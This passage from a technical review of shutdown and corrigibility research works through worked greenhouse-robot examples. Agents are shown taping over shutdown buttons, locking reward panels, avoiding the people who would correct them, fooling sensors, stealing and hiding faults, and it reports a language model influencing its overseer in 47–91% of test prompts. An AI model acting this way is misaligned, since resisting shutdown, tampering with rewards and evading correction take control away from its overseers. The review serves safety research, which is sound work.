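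The guarantee weakens gradually when the agent has to learn its utilities. With the weights above, if the agent's estimate of its total score is never off by more than 0.01 and its planning loses at most 0.01, Nayebi's bound on the chance of a violation is (0.01 + 4 × 0.01) × (1 + 1/3 + 1), or about 12%. This is a worst case, but guaranteeing a much lower chance with this bound would require smaller errors.

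An agent that always waits also has limited use. The greenhouse robot would have to ask before picking each tomato, and the benefit would depend on someone paying attention to every request. Nayebi describes a fully corrigible agent whose overseer approves everything, including an action worth −2 when shutdown would have been worth −1.

Nayebi argues that a single reward can't achieve the same thing. The proof covers environments where the agent can shut itself down for a reward of 0 or rewire its reward to more than twice the highest genuine level, and where the reward wrongly counts some disasters as good. No single reward function satisfies all five of Soares and colleagues' desiderata in every such environment. Much of the result depends on the rewiring action, which a maximizer takes whenever it can. Because the methods of Holtman and Hudson make other assumptions, the result doesn't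 rule them out. Nayebi's own agent also adds its five weighted utilities into one number, so its advantage comes from what that number measures. The multi-step proof for this agent assumes that the number stays within fixed limits, which excludes rewiring of this kind.

### Giving the ranking to a learner with one reward signal

A designer could therefore add up the five scores and give the total to an ordinary reinforcement learner as its reward. This works if the agent considers only the current step. With a longer horizon, the safety rewards themselves can give it a reason to avoid shutdown.

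Suppose the grower is about to switch the robot off for good, which would end its safety rewards. A robot that waits and tells the truth earns 7 + 4 = 11 per step, apart from its task reward. With γ = 0.9, these rewards over all later steps are worth 99. Taping over the button without asking reduces its reward by 14 for failing to wait, 5 for the broken switch and at most 3 for side effects, a total of at most 22. Since this is less than 99, the robot tapes over the button to keep collecting its rewards for deference.

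A larger weight on waiting wouldn't solve this, because it would raise the later rewards too. Nayebi's proof for several rounds has the same problem, since the weights can meet its conditions only if γ is below 1/2, or below 1/3 with side effects scored as above. For higher values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards at a fixed limit. But if the same limit applies at every step, clipping shrinks the immediate penalty along with the later rewards, so the conditions still fail.

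The bound also weakens as the run gets longer. With γ = 0.3, the total for ten steps is about 73,000 times the bound for the first step, because a violation late in the run hardly affects a return calculated at the start. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the bound guarantees nothing unless the errors are exactly zero. Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every tampered-with agent, whether it will ever misbehave. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but a continual learner would need new checks as it changed.

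The designer could instead keep the utilities separate. The robot would first find the actions that score best on waiting, then narrow those by their scores on the state of the switch, and so on down to the task. Each utility would need its own signal and value estimate, since the robot can't recover five scores from their sum. The robot would also have to judge the safety utilities one step at a time, or receive the same safety rewards after shutdown as before, so that it gained nothing by staying on.

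Neural networks make strict ranking difficult because their estimates are almost never exactly equal. If two actions should both score 7 for waiting but the network estimates 6.99 and 7.01, the agent picks the second regardless of how well each one does the task. The designer would have to make the agent ignore differences below some limit, but an agent that learns for years might then find actions that each reduce its deference by slightly less than that limit.

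For language models, Nayebi suggests deriving the signals from the probability that the model assigns to stopping, tests of factual accuracy, and distances between the model's internal states. A greenhouse robot would need instruments that detect whether its switch still works, whether its reports are true, and what its actions have made impossible. These instruments would have to stay accurate for as long as the robot kept learning, because it would get more reward by exploiting their mistakes.

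## Changing the reward function while the agent learns

Nayebi's agent depends on instruments that stay accurate for years. Silver and Sutton expect the reward to contain mistakes and propose correcting them as they appear. In their sketch, the reward function is a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with its user and environment as input and outputs a single number. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and the network is fine-tuned on these reports.

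Silver and Sutton describe a bi-level optimization in which the agent maximizes a combination of measured signals, while the system adjusts that combination to maximize the user's feedback. A small amount of human data could then guide a large amount of learning. If an AI told to make paperclips began using up the Earth's resources, they argue, signs of human concern would change its goal long before the resources ran out. People also set each other goals and revise them when someone exploits a loophole. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this approach doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

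In the greenhouse, the robot might start with a reward for the weight of the fruit it picks. When the grower complains about unripe tomatoes, the system shifts some of the reward from weight to color. The proposal works if the robot does nothing to prevent or distort that change.

### The dispute with Byrnes

Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the proposal would fail. He works full-time on aligning reinforcement learning agents and agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents are the likely future of powerful AI.

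Byrnes's first objection is that an agent can raise any measured signal in ways nobody wanted. It could strap the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. User feedback is also a measured signal, and the agent could raise it by pressuring the user. Adjusting the reward doesn't help if every available setting has this problem. Byrnes describes the possible rewards as "a 100-dimensional snake pit" when the system can combine a hundred signals in any proportion.

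Byrnes claims that every setting is dangerous, but supports this with examples rather than a proof. Silver and Sutton could also reply that a reward that would be disastrous if maximized without limit may do little harm in a week, after which the user can change it. Engineers already train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this cycle to keep producing impressive and profitable agents for quite a while. The cycle stops working when an agent can plan around the engineers. Such an agent would see a coming change to its reward as an obstacle, and might hide its faults so that nobody sees a need for the change.

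One reader replied that agents that cheat on their rewards aren't very useful, so companies will have to solve the problem before they can build powerful agents. Byrnes answered that an owner could hold a reward button and press it only after checking that a plan had worked, for instance when the profits were in the bank. Such an agent could make a lot of money until it was able to seize the button. The reader objected that this checking would lose most of the value of automation. They ended up disagreeing mainly about how reliably people can tell good work from bad. Byrnes thinks people can judge profits reliably but not alignment research, where wrong arguments often convince them.

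Another reader suggested that a young agent would try to pressure its user, fail, receive bad feedback and learn not to. Byrnes compared this to a chess program that learns early that losing its queen is bad, and later discovers when a queen sacrifice wins. But Byrnes conceded that continual learning helps when an agent wrongly expects an untried action to be good, because the agent will usually try the action, get a poor reward and correct its estimate. The exceptions are actions that can't be undone, which could include rewriting its own reward function, and experiences that the agent deliberately avoids, which could include meeting a person who would correct it.

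Byrnes has since extended the argument to any agent that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning or by search and planning, including those that Silver's and Sutton's new companies want to build. He also adds two points about adjustable rewards. First, if the reward function is a trained network, a strong maximizer will tend to find inputs on which the network is badly wrong. Penalizing unfamiliar situations would limit this, but would also rule out the new ideas that such agents are supposed to have. Second, a part of the reward that the agent has never triggered has not affected what it has learned to value. Suppose the greenhouse robot's reward includes a penalty of 100 for injuring a worker, and the robot has never injured anyone. If the robot learns values only from experience, those values give it no reason to keep the penalty when it gets a chance to delete it.

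Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, because human brains also learn from reward and many people care about one another. The prediction that these agents would kill people if they could is an extrapolation from much weaker systems. Researchers can mathematically examine the narrower claim that an agent able to foresee a change in its reward has a reason to interfere with that change.

### Choosing whom to ask

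Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. The value of a policy to this agent is

V = E[ Σ P(R | h) · R(h) ]

Here h is the complete history of what the agent did and saw, and the sum runs over all the reward functions R it might learn. P(R | h) is the probability the learning process assigns to R after that history, and R(h) is the score R gives the history. The agent can therefore raise V by doing well on the right reward function, or by steering the learning process towards one that is easier to satisfy.

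Suppose the greenhouse robot doesn't know whether its job is to pick tomatoes or cucumbers. Picking the right crop is worth 10 if it's tomatoes and 4 if it's cucumbers, which are harder to reach. Picking the wrong crop is worth 0. The first person the robot asks decides which job it has. The grower is equally likely to name either crop, so asking the grower is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 on average. One worker always says tomatoes, so asking that worker is worth 10, and the robot asks the worker instead of the grower.

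Now suppose the worker is at the far end of the greenhouse, and walking there reduces the robot's reward by 2, whichever job is right. If the robot doesn't ask anyone, it treats the two jobs as equally likely.

| Plan | Value as the robot calculates it | Score if the job is tomatoes | Score if the job is cucumbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick tomatoes without asking | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Ask the grower and obey | 7 | 10 or 0 | 4 or 0 |
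| Walk to the worker, then pick tomatoes | 8 | 8 | −2 |

Walking to the worker is certain to score 2 less than picking tomatoes straight away, whichever job is right. The robot still prefers the walk, because hearing "tomatoes" makes the easier job count as the right one. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

They define two properties that a learning process should have. One is that it should be unriggable, meaning that the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. The greenhouse process is riggable because asking the grower gives an even mix of the reward functions for the two jobs, while asking the worker gives only the one for tomatoes.

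The stronger property is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The sum runs over the possible environments μ. The agent's actions can reveal which environment it is in, but can't change which reward function is correct in that environment.

The difference between an unriggable and an uninfluenceable process appears if a manager replaces the worker. If the grower and the manager have agreed on a crop beforehand, the robot gets the same answer from either, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each instead tosses a coin to choose the crop, asking either is worth 7, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because the two disagree half the time, and the robot's choice of whom to ask then determines its job.

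An agent can badly abuse a process that is only unriggable. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win with that color. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded when the other side wins, and it does this because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The process is still unriggable because each color remains equally likely to be the one whose victory is rewarded.

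Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible environments, that gives the same average reward function after every history and therefore the same best behavior. The agent then behaves as if it were discovering facts, but these can be facts about reward functions that nobody intended. For example, if the grower and manager toss coins, then in one equivalent process the right reward when both would answer "tomatoes" is 1.5 times the tomato reward minus half the cucumber reward.

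Another theorem shows that the best policy never sacrifices reward with certainty, as the robot does by walking to the worker, if the learning process is unriggable, but would do so under any riggable process for some choice of the reward functions being learned. An agent with a riggable process may still waste no reward. If the walk lost 4 instead of 2, asking the worker would be worth only 6, and the robot would ask the grower.

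The incentive is proportional to the bias. If the worker said "tomatoes" 51% of the time instead of always, the agent would gain only 0.06 by asking the worker. The incentive also grows with the horizon. Values of 10 and 4 correspond to rewards of 1 and 0.4 per step with γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.999, the same rewards make the two jobs worth 1,000 and 400, and the agent would gain 6 from the same bias of one percentage point.

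### An agent that avoids the question

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas with Q-learning in a small gridworld. The agent could collect money, which gave a reward of 10 if its proper career was banking, or a stethoscope, which gave a reward of 1 if its proper career was medicine. It lost 0.1 reward with each step and learned its career from the first parent it visited.

When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent walked to her and back before taking the money, earning 9.5 in total instead of the 9.9 it would have earned by going straight to the money. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent asked neither and took the money, which it valued at 4.9 because it still counted the two careers as equally likely. Under the correct reward function it earned −0.1, while the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

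The same thing can happen in the greenhouse. If the robot can predict that the grower will say "cucumbers", asking is worth 4 and picking tomatoes without asking is worth 5, so the robot stays away from the grower. It doesn't need to deceive or pressure anyone, so this failure is likely to appear earlier than the ones Byrnes describes.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it at run time. Silver and Sutton propose such a process, since the reward keeps changing with the user's satisfaction.

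The suggested fix is for the agent to maximize the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed default policy. In the greenhouse, this could be the job the grower would have named if the robot had gone straight to the grower and asked. What the worker says then makes no difference, and neither does avoiding the grower. In the gridworld tests, agents built this way went directly to the money in the first case and the stethoscope in the second.

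This repair doesn't work well for correcting mistakes by trial and error. Suppose the robot discovers that flooding an aisle makes picking faster, and the grower changes the reward to penalize floods. If the robot had only stood beside the grower, there would have been no flood and no new penalty, so the robot ignores the change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out this weakness in general terms. The weakness matters a great deal for Silver and Sutton's proposal, in which people revise the reward because of what the agent has done.

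### Protecting the old reward or ignoring the new one

Everitt and colleagues asked which kinds of agent have a reason to tamper with the program that calculates their reward. Suppose a control panel sets the greenhouse robot's reward, which is now 1 for each step of picking tomatoes. At the end of this step, the grower will change the reward to 0.4 for each step of picking cucumbers and nothing for picking tomatoes. The robot can use this step to lock the panel, but it earns no reward while doing so. It could also raise the tomato reward to 100 at the same time.

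An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximizes the reward it will actually receive. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, leaving the panel alone is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, locking it is worth 9, and raising the reward to 100 is worth 900.

Alternatively, the agent can predict what will happen and score it with its current reward function. Raising the reward to 100 then gains the agent nothing, because the current function still gives 1 for each step of picking tomatoes. But the agent may still have an incentive to lock the panel, depending on what it assumes about its future behavior. If it foresees that the change will make it pick cucumbers, which the current function scores at 0, leaving the panel alone is worth only 1. Leaving the panel alone is worth 10 if the agent instead plans as though it will always act on the current function.

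| How the agent scores its plans | Leave the panel alone | Lock it | Raise the reward to 100 and lock it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive | 4.6 | 9 | 900 |
| By today's function, foreseeing that its behavior will change | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| By today's function, ignoring that its behavior will change | 10 | 9 | 9 |

An agent that scores plans by the reward it will receive doesn't always resist correction. Suppose the robot could lock the panel but not alter the setting, and the grower were about to offer 2 per step for cucumbers. Leaving the panel unlocked would be worth 19 and locking it 9, so the robot would leave it unlocked. An agent that scores plans by its current reward function, and foresees how the change would alter its behavior, would lock the panel however large the new reward was.

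Everitt and colleagues illustrate the three designs with a gridworld in which the reward function wrongly favors rocks over diamonds until the agent passes a user, who corrects the function. The ordinary agent rewrites its reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. The agent that protects its current reward function avoids the user and collects rocks. The agent that ignores future changes doesn't avoid the user or alter the reward function, and it collects diamonds as intended. Everitt and colleagues derived these behaviors from the agents' objectives and did not train any agents.

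Both ways of using today's reward function have drawbacks. An agent that protects its reward function guards it against accidents and thieves, but also resists changes its owner wants to make. An agent that ignores future changes neither protects its reward function nor prepares for a new one. For example, the robot will pull up the cucumber plants today if that makes the tomatoes slightly easier to reach, even when the grower has announced that tomorrow's crop is cucumbers.

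The indifference also requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If workers read the panel and bring more crates when it shows a certain setting, the robot has a reason to choose that setting. Silver and Sutton's users would probably want to see their agent's goal, and might treat the agent differently because of it.

### Which kind of agent would a continual learner be?

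Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could plan with a world model that predicts the consequences of its actions, including the reward. If this model learns to predict the reward the agent actually receives, it will eventually predict what happens when a user revises the reward function. The agent would then be of the ordinary kind and have a reason to influence the revision. If the model predicts only events in the world, and the current reward network scores them, the agent could be either of the other two kinds.

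One of Byrnes's examples suggests that the agent might protect its present values. Many people avoid addictive drugs, although taking them would be rewarding, because they don't want to become addicted. Some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward function to suit their present values. An agent that judges plans with a learned critic could likewise judge a proposed correction by its present values, and resist it if the two conflict.

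Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes to its behavior, while some versions of Sarsa may take them into account. This difference follows from how the algorithms treat overrides. Ignoring future changes solves only part of the problem, because ordinary Q-learning still learns from whatever reward it receives. If the greenhouse robot can see the panel, it will learn that states where the panel shows 100 are extremely valuable, and it will try to reach them.

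To use the current reward function, a learner needs either a model whose predictions it can rescore after every change or a store of past experience whose rewards it can recalculate. Oak Lab's algorithms are meant to work without stored experience, so its agent would have to rely on a model.

Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that treats whatever its user tells it as evidence about a fixed, intended reward function, much like the robot in the off-switch game. This agent could plan for a possible change of crop and leave the cucumbers standing. Its only incentive to influence the user's instructions is to make them more informative. That is usually desirable, though the agent might interrogate its user forcefully to learn more. As described in the previous section, such an agent may also dismiss a valid correction if its model of the user is wrong.

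It also requires that the reward not depend directly on the evidence the user provides. Silver and Sutton would use reports of satisfaction to adjust the reward function, and also list people's reports of pain, tiredness and enjoyment among the possible rewards. If the same report serves both purposes, the agent has a reason to obtain favorable reports whether or not they are true.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the designs. The agent would learn the intended reward from evidence and plan for likely revisions, but ignore the possibility that someone might replace the learning process itself. If the process went wrong, the agent's owner could freeze the reward function without the agent resisting.

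### Fooling the scale

An agent that leaves its reward function alone may still feed it false information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have reached its destination, and stops driving. The rewards that Silver and Sutton list, such as heart rates and exam results, all depend on instruments or records that an agent might influence.

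One remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the raw signal. If the greenhouse robot hangs a picture of full trays in front of its camera, a good predictive model will still represent the trays as empty, because the robot needs accurate beliefs to plan.

The reward function must then read those beliefs, which is difficult when the model keeps learning. Suppose the model stores 90% confidence that a tray is full as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and the reward equals the first number. After further training, the model might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The reward would fall from 0.9 to 0.1, although nothing in the greenhouse has changed.

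An agent that foresees this may try to stop learning so that its model stays the same, or arrange for the reward function to change along with the model. An agent that ignores future changes does neither, but it still receives the wrong reward until someone updates the function. A continual learner's model never stops changing, so its reward function would need constant updates just to keep the same meaning. The grower's corrections would be mixed in with these updates, making it harder to notice if the agent had influenced one.

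### What the results assume

| Question | Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning | Scoring plans by today's reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Must the world stay fixed and every state be reachable again? | No | Its rules must stay fixed, but states need not be reachable again |
| Must learning die away? | No, but the theory judges a run by the reward function learned at its end | No |
| Must values be exact? | Any bias creates some incentive, though a small bias creates a small one | Nearly, if the agent is to leave the panel alone |
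| What must the agent know or not know? | How answers affect its reward, and for uninfluenceable learning, which facts determine the right one | Today's reward function, and it must plan as if later changes won't affect its behavior |
| What does the result cover? | Changes of reward | Changes of reward, and shutdown if it works by changing the reward |

The first two questions are less of a problem for both sets of results than for the theorems on interruption, because these results describe the incentives an agent's objective creates, not what a learning algorithm converges to. But each analysis assumes a run of fixed length. A continual learner that receives corrections for as long as it runs has no final reward function, so designers would have to decide which of its successive reward functions counts.

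Approximate values cause the same problem here as they did for Q-learning and the greenhouse button. The robot that ignores future changes to its reward function loses only one step's reward by locking the panel, however long its horizon.

The fourth question is hardest for an agent that ignores future changes. Like Orseau and Armstrong's planner, this agent relies on a false prediction of its own behavior, and a learner with a good model of itself could correct that prediction. Hudson's transformed agent avoids this difficulty because it really can refuse the change.

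### Why correcting a reward is harder than stopping an agent

After an interruption, the robot should go back to behaving as if nobody will interrupt it again, whereas a correction to its reward function is meant to change its behavior. A designer therefore can't make the learning algorithm ignore corrections the way Orseau and Armstrong made it ignore interruptions. The robot has to learn from the new reward without having any reason to influence what that reward will be.

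Off-policy learning doesn't protect against an incentive to influence the reward. A correction changes the reward, which every algorithm in the earlier comparison uses, whereas an override changes the robot's next action, which Q-learning's update leaves out.

A stop also takes effect at once, whereas a model-free learner responds to a changed reward only as it unlearns its old values. Suppose the greenhouse robot uses Q-learning with γ = 0.9, a step size of 0.1 and no random exploration. It values picking tomatoes at 10 and picking cucumbers at 9, because picking cucumbers wastes one step before it returns to the tomatoes. The grower now changes the reward to 0 for tomatoes and 0.4 for cucumbers. Each time the robot picks tomatoes, its estimate for them falls by only 1%, because most of the estimate consists of future reward it still expects. It goes back to the tomatoes 92 times before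 it settles on cucumbers. With γ = 0.99, it goes back more than 900 times.

Raising the step size would speed this up but make the estimates noisier. A planner that scores its predictions with the current reward function could switch crops at the next step, if its model already covers cucumbers.

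## Agents with no preference about how long they run

Most of the designs so far start with an agent that has a stake in whether it keeps running, and then try to cancel that stake. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks where the stake comes from. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, tries neither to prevent nor to cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems show how hard it is to meet all these requirements at once. They also suggest designing an agent that cares how well it does in a run of any given length but not how long the run is.

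### Press, leave or prevent

Suppose the greenhouse robot thinks a worker will press its button with probability 0.5 if it leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press, and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. Its choice affects only these probabilities. Continuing to run is worth 10 to the robot.

| Option | Chance of a press | Value if being off is worth 0 | Value if being off is worth 12 |
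|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 9 | 10.2 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 5 | 11 |
| Press | 0.9 | 1 | 11.8 |

Leaving the button alone is never the best option here. The first theorem generalizes this without numbers. An agent that prefers staying on, however slightly, will reliably choose to prevent a press, and one that prefers being off will reliably choose to cause one.

The proof makes six assumptions about the agent. Its ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It looks at least one step ahead. It prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better. It doesn't care about shifts of probability between outcomes it ranks equally. Finally, it objects to tampering with the button only if it dislikes the results.

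Thornley doubts that designers could rely on training the agent to dislike tampering, though this makes the last assumption look like the easiest to break. An agent could install a decoy button, talk people out of pressing the real one, or build a version of itself that doesn't respond to the real button. If designers trained the agent against some of these tricks, nobody could tell whether it had learned a general aversion to tampering or just a list of forbidden tricks. Nor could anyone tell how large a gain would overcome the aversion.

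### Why useful agents care about the button

The second theorem concerns how often an agent will have a preference about the button. It assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or ranks them equal. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It can find from zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, and for a given length it prefers more facts to fewer. That makes 36 pairs of a short run and a long one. If the agent ranks three facts in a short run equal to two in a long one, it must prefer four facts in a short run to two in a long one, because an option better than one of two equally ranked options is also better than the other. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. An agent that makes finer distinctions between outcomes will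 more often have a reason to tamper with the button.

In practice, tampering uses up time and energy, so a weak preference might not be enough to motivate it. The third theorem shows that a patient agent will accept a loss to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and is indifferent between running for an extra step without finding anything and shutting down a step earlier. It then prefers finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first and shutting down, so it will give up 50 facts now to stay on for one more step. A similar argument shows that an agent that prefers to be off will accept a loss to cause a press.

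An agent will give up far more reward to avoid shutdown if it is built to pursue reward over a long life. Suppose workers will switch the greenhouse robot off after n steps unless it spends all n steps getting the order cancelled, which earns no reward. Picking until the shutdown is worth (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), while resisting and then picking forever is worth γⁿ/(1 − γ). Resisting is better as long as γⁿ is above one half. The robot will therefore give up as many as 6 steps of picking to stay on with γ = 0.9, 68 with γ = 0.99, and 692 with γ = 0.999. The average-reward agent from an earlier section would give up any finite number of steps.

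Thornley considers making agents impatient, but every degree of impatience reduces either their usefulness or their willingness to shut down. Silver and Sutton want agents that accept losses now for gains years later, so impatience would defeat much of their purpose. The designers would have to make tampering require a greater sacrifice than such a patient agent would accept, in every situation it might meet.

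The theorems describe an agent that has already been trained, so they apply to a continual learner at any given moment, with whatever preferences it has then. They do not require a fixed environment or learning that diminishes over time. The agent's value estimates need not be exact either, although errors can obscure a weak preference.

### Preferences only between lives of equal length

The second and third theorems assume complete preferences. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is the whole course of a run up to shutdown. The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four in runs of the same length. But it would have no preference between three facts in a short run and two in a long one, even if the short run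 yielded four instead. Here, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

Thornley argues that an agent with no preference about how long it runs has no reason to give anything up to resist shutdown, so it would not resist half the time, as might be expected. Outside a simple test world, the agent never chooses between definite lengths, because whatever it does, it could be shut down earlier or later. A competent agent gives every length some probability, since an agent that had ruled one out could never learn otherwise. Resisting therefore only shifts probability from short runs to long ones, and the agent has no preference between them. Similarly, a customer who likes all the flavors on an ice-cream wheel equally has no reason to bribe the seller to bias the spin. Thornley uses the term "neutrality" for this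 property of not giving anything up to shift probability between run lengths.

To apply Thornley's numbers to the greenhouse, suppose the robot can either pick one tray of tomatoes now or spend the step jamming its button. If it is still running at the next step, it picks two more trays.

| Choice | Chance of running a second step | Trays if it runs one step | Trays if it runs two steps | Average |
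|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 10% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Jam the button | 90% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer compares the averages and jams the button, while a neutral agent compares the results for each run length separately. Leaving the button alone gives one more tray than jamming it, whether the run is short or long, so the neutral agent leaves it alone. It can do this while knowing that jamming would work, so unlike Orseau and Armstrong's planner, it needs no false prediction.

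The proof covers every situation in which some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good for each possible length of time the agent might run, and better for at least one. Thornley thinks this condition nearly always holds, because resisting uses resources that the agent could have put into its task. The condition fails if the agent builds a factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the best site, so designers should provide several independent ways to shut the agent down. It can also fail if the agent would treat surviving after resistance as a sign of its power, and so expect more from running for a long time after resisting. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little into resisting, since surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power, and therefore expects its resistance to fail nearly always.

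Neutrality does not settle many ordinary choices. Suppose the robot can pick one tray now and none later, or tend seedlings now and pick three trays at the second step. Tending yields more trays only if the robot runs for both steps. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up the values for each length without weighting them by their probabilities. Picking now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and tending scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the robot tends the seedlings. Such agents can make long-term investments, acting as you might if you were certain that you could not change your chance of dying at any moment.

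### Recklessness and unlikely lengths

An agent with no preference about how long it runs might take terrible risks. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its owner $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another $100 either way. Working leads to an early shutdown 1% of the time and stealing 99% of the time, so working brings in $100 on average and stealing $3. The neutral agent still steals, because stealing earns more if it is shut down early ($2 rather than $1) and more if it keeps running ($102 rather than $101).

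Thornley points out that the thief at least lets people switch it off, and they can then retrain it to dislike theft. This is an advantage over an agent that steals and resists shutdown, but it depends on people noticing the theft and being able to repair the damage. A continual learner could also discover that theft ends its reward. But it would be learning that early shutdowns lose it reward, and an agent that acted on this in general would no longer be neutral.

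Ignoring probabilities also gives too much weight to very unlikely lengths. The robot in the seedling example tends its seedlings even with a 99% chance that it will shut down before the harvest. Tending then yields 0.03 trays on average, compared with 1 for picking. Thornley's answer is to scale the values in training so that the agent acts as though each length had some chosen probability. If the second step has a weight of only 1%, the robot picks. But these weights come from training, not from the agent's current evidence, so the robot carries on as before when the owner announces that the greenhouse will close tomorrow. An agent meant to run for years would need sensible weights for an enormous number of possible lengths, and revising them would amount to changing its goal, which raises the difficulties described in the previous section.

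Neutral agents may also arrange in advance to resist shutdown only when continuing would bring a high reward. Suppose an agent has earned $2 by the end of its second step, and a coin toss determines whether a third step would bring $3 or nothing. People usually shut the agent down before the third step if $3 is on offer. In Thornley's example, a helper robot that resists shutdown only in that case raises the average total of the long runs from $2.50 to $3.33, because more of them now include the $3. The short runs still bring $2. If the agent gives both lengths equal weight, it will build the helper if that costs less than about $0.42. Once the coin has landed, resisting no longer improves the result for either length, so the agent has to commit to resisting beforehand. Thornley expects this to take substantial resources and usually be easy to notice. A continual learner may need fewer resources,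 since habits it trains today can govern what it does later.

### A reward that shrinks with repetition

To train neutrality, designers can use a reward called DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent plays a series of short runs in worlds that look identical to it, and earns less for choosing a length it has already chosen often. In run i, collecting a coin of value c gives

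reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs with the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds a third. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the short run and a coin worth 4 in the long one. Dividing each coin's value by m, the most the agent can collect in a run of that length, makes both coins worth 1, so neither length starts with an advantage. If λ, the discount factor for repeating a length, is 0.9 and the agent takes the long run first, a second long run would earn 0.95 and a short one 1.05. After ten long runs in a row, another long run would earn 0.59 and a short one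 1.69.

An agent that remembered its earlier choices could alternate between the two run lengths. The trainer therefore hides those choices, so the agent does best by choosing each length with probability one half. If a series has at least two runs, any policy that maximizes expected reward over the series is neutral about run length and collects as much as it can in whichever length it chooses.

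Cullen and colleagues measure both neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of run length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split and 0 for an agent that always makes the same choice. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. An agent that takes the coin worth 2 in a short run therefore scores the same for usefulness as one that takes the coin worth 4 in a long run.

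The first test of the scheme used a simple tabular learner in a single gridworld. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds, in series of 32 runs, and tested them on 200 unseen ones. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the choice.

| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
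|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

The ordinary agents were more useful than the DReST agents in the gridworlds they had trained on and less useful in new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorizing their training gridworlds. The DReST agents' neutrality of 0.75 is what an agent would score by choosing one length 79% of the time, so they still noticeably favored one length.

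The most relevant test gave less encouraging results. In 100 prompts, the language model could influence a human overseer, which would bring more reward on average but reduce oversight, or choose an alternative that brought more reward for a given length of run and kept oversight intact. The model trained on ordinary reward influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST model 47% of the time. A neutral agent in Thornley's sense would never have done so. The 47% rate is close to what a model would produce if it had learned to choose between long and short runs with equal probability, but not to ignore the difference in length when weighing other things. Cullen and colleagues leave a proper test of neutrality under uncertainty to future work. The large shutdown tests that Biyani and colleagues published in October, with Thornley as a co-author, used only language models without DReST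 training.

### One unbroken life

DReST requires many short, similar runs, an agent that forgets how long the earlier ones lasted, and a trainer who keeps count of those lengths. These conditions aren't met when an agent has a single continuous run. In that case, i is 1 and a is 0, so the factor that rewards variety is always 1 and has no effect. The length of the run is also unknown until it ends. Cullen and colleagues hope that neutrality will be easier to train than good values, partly because a trainer can easily observe length, but this doesn't help when the agent runs only once.

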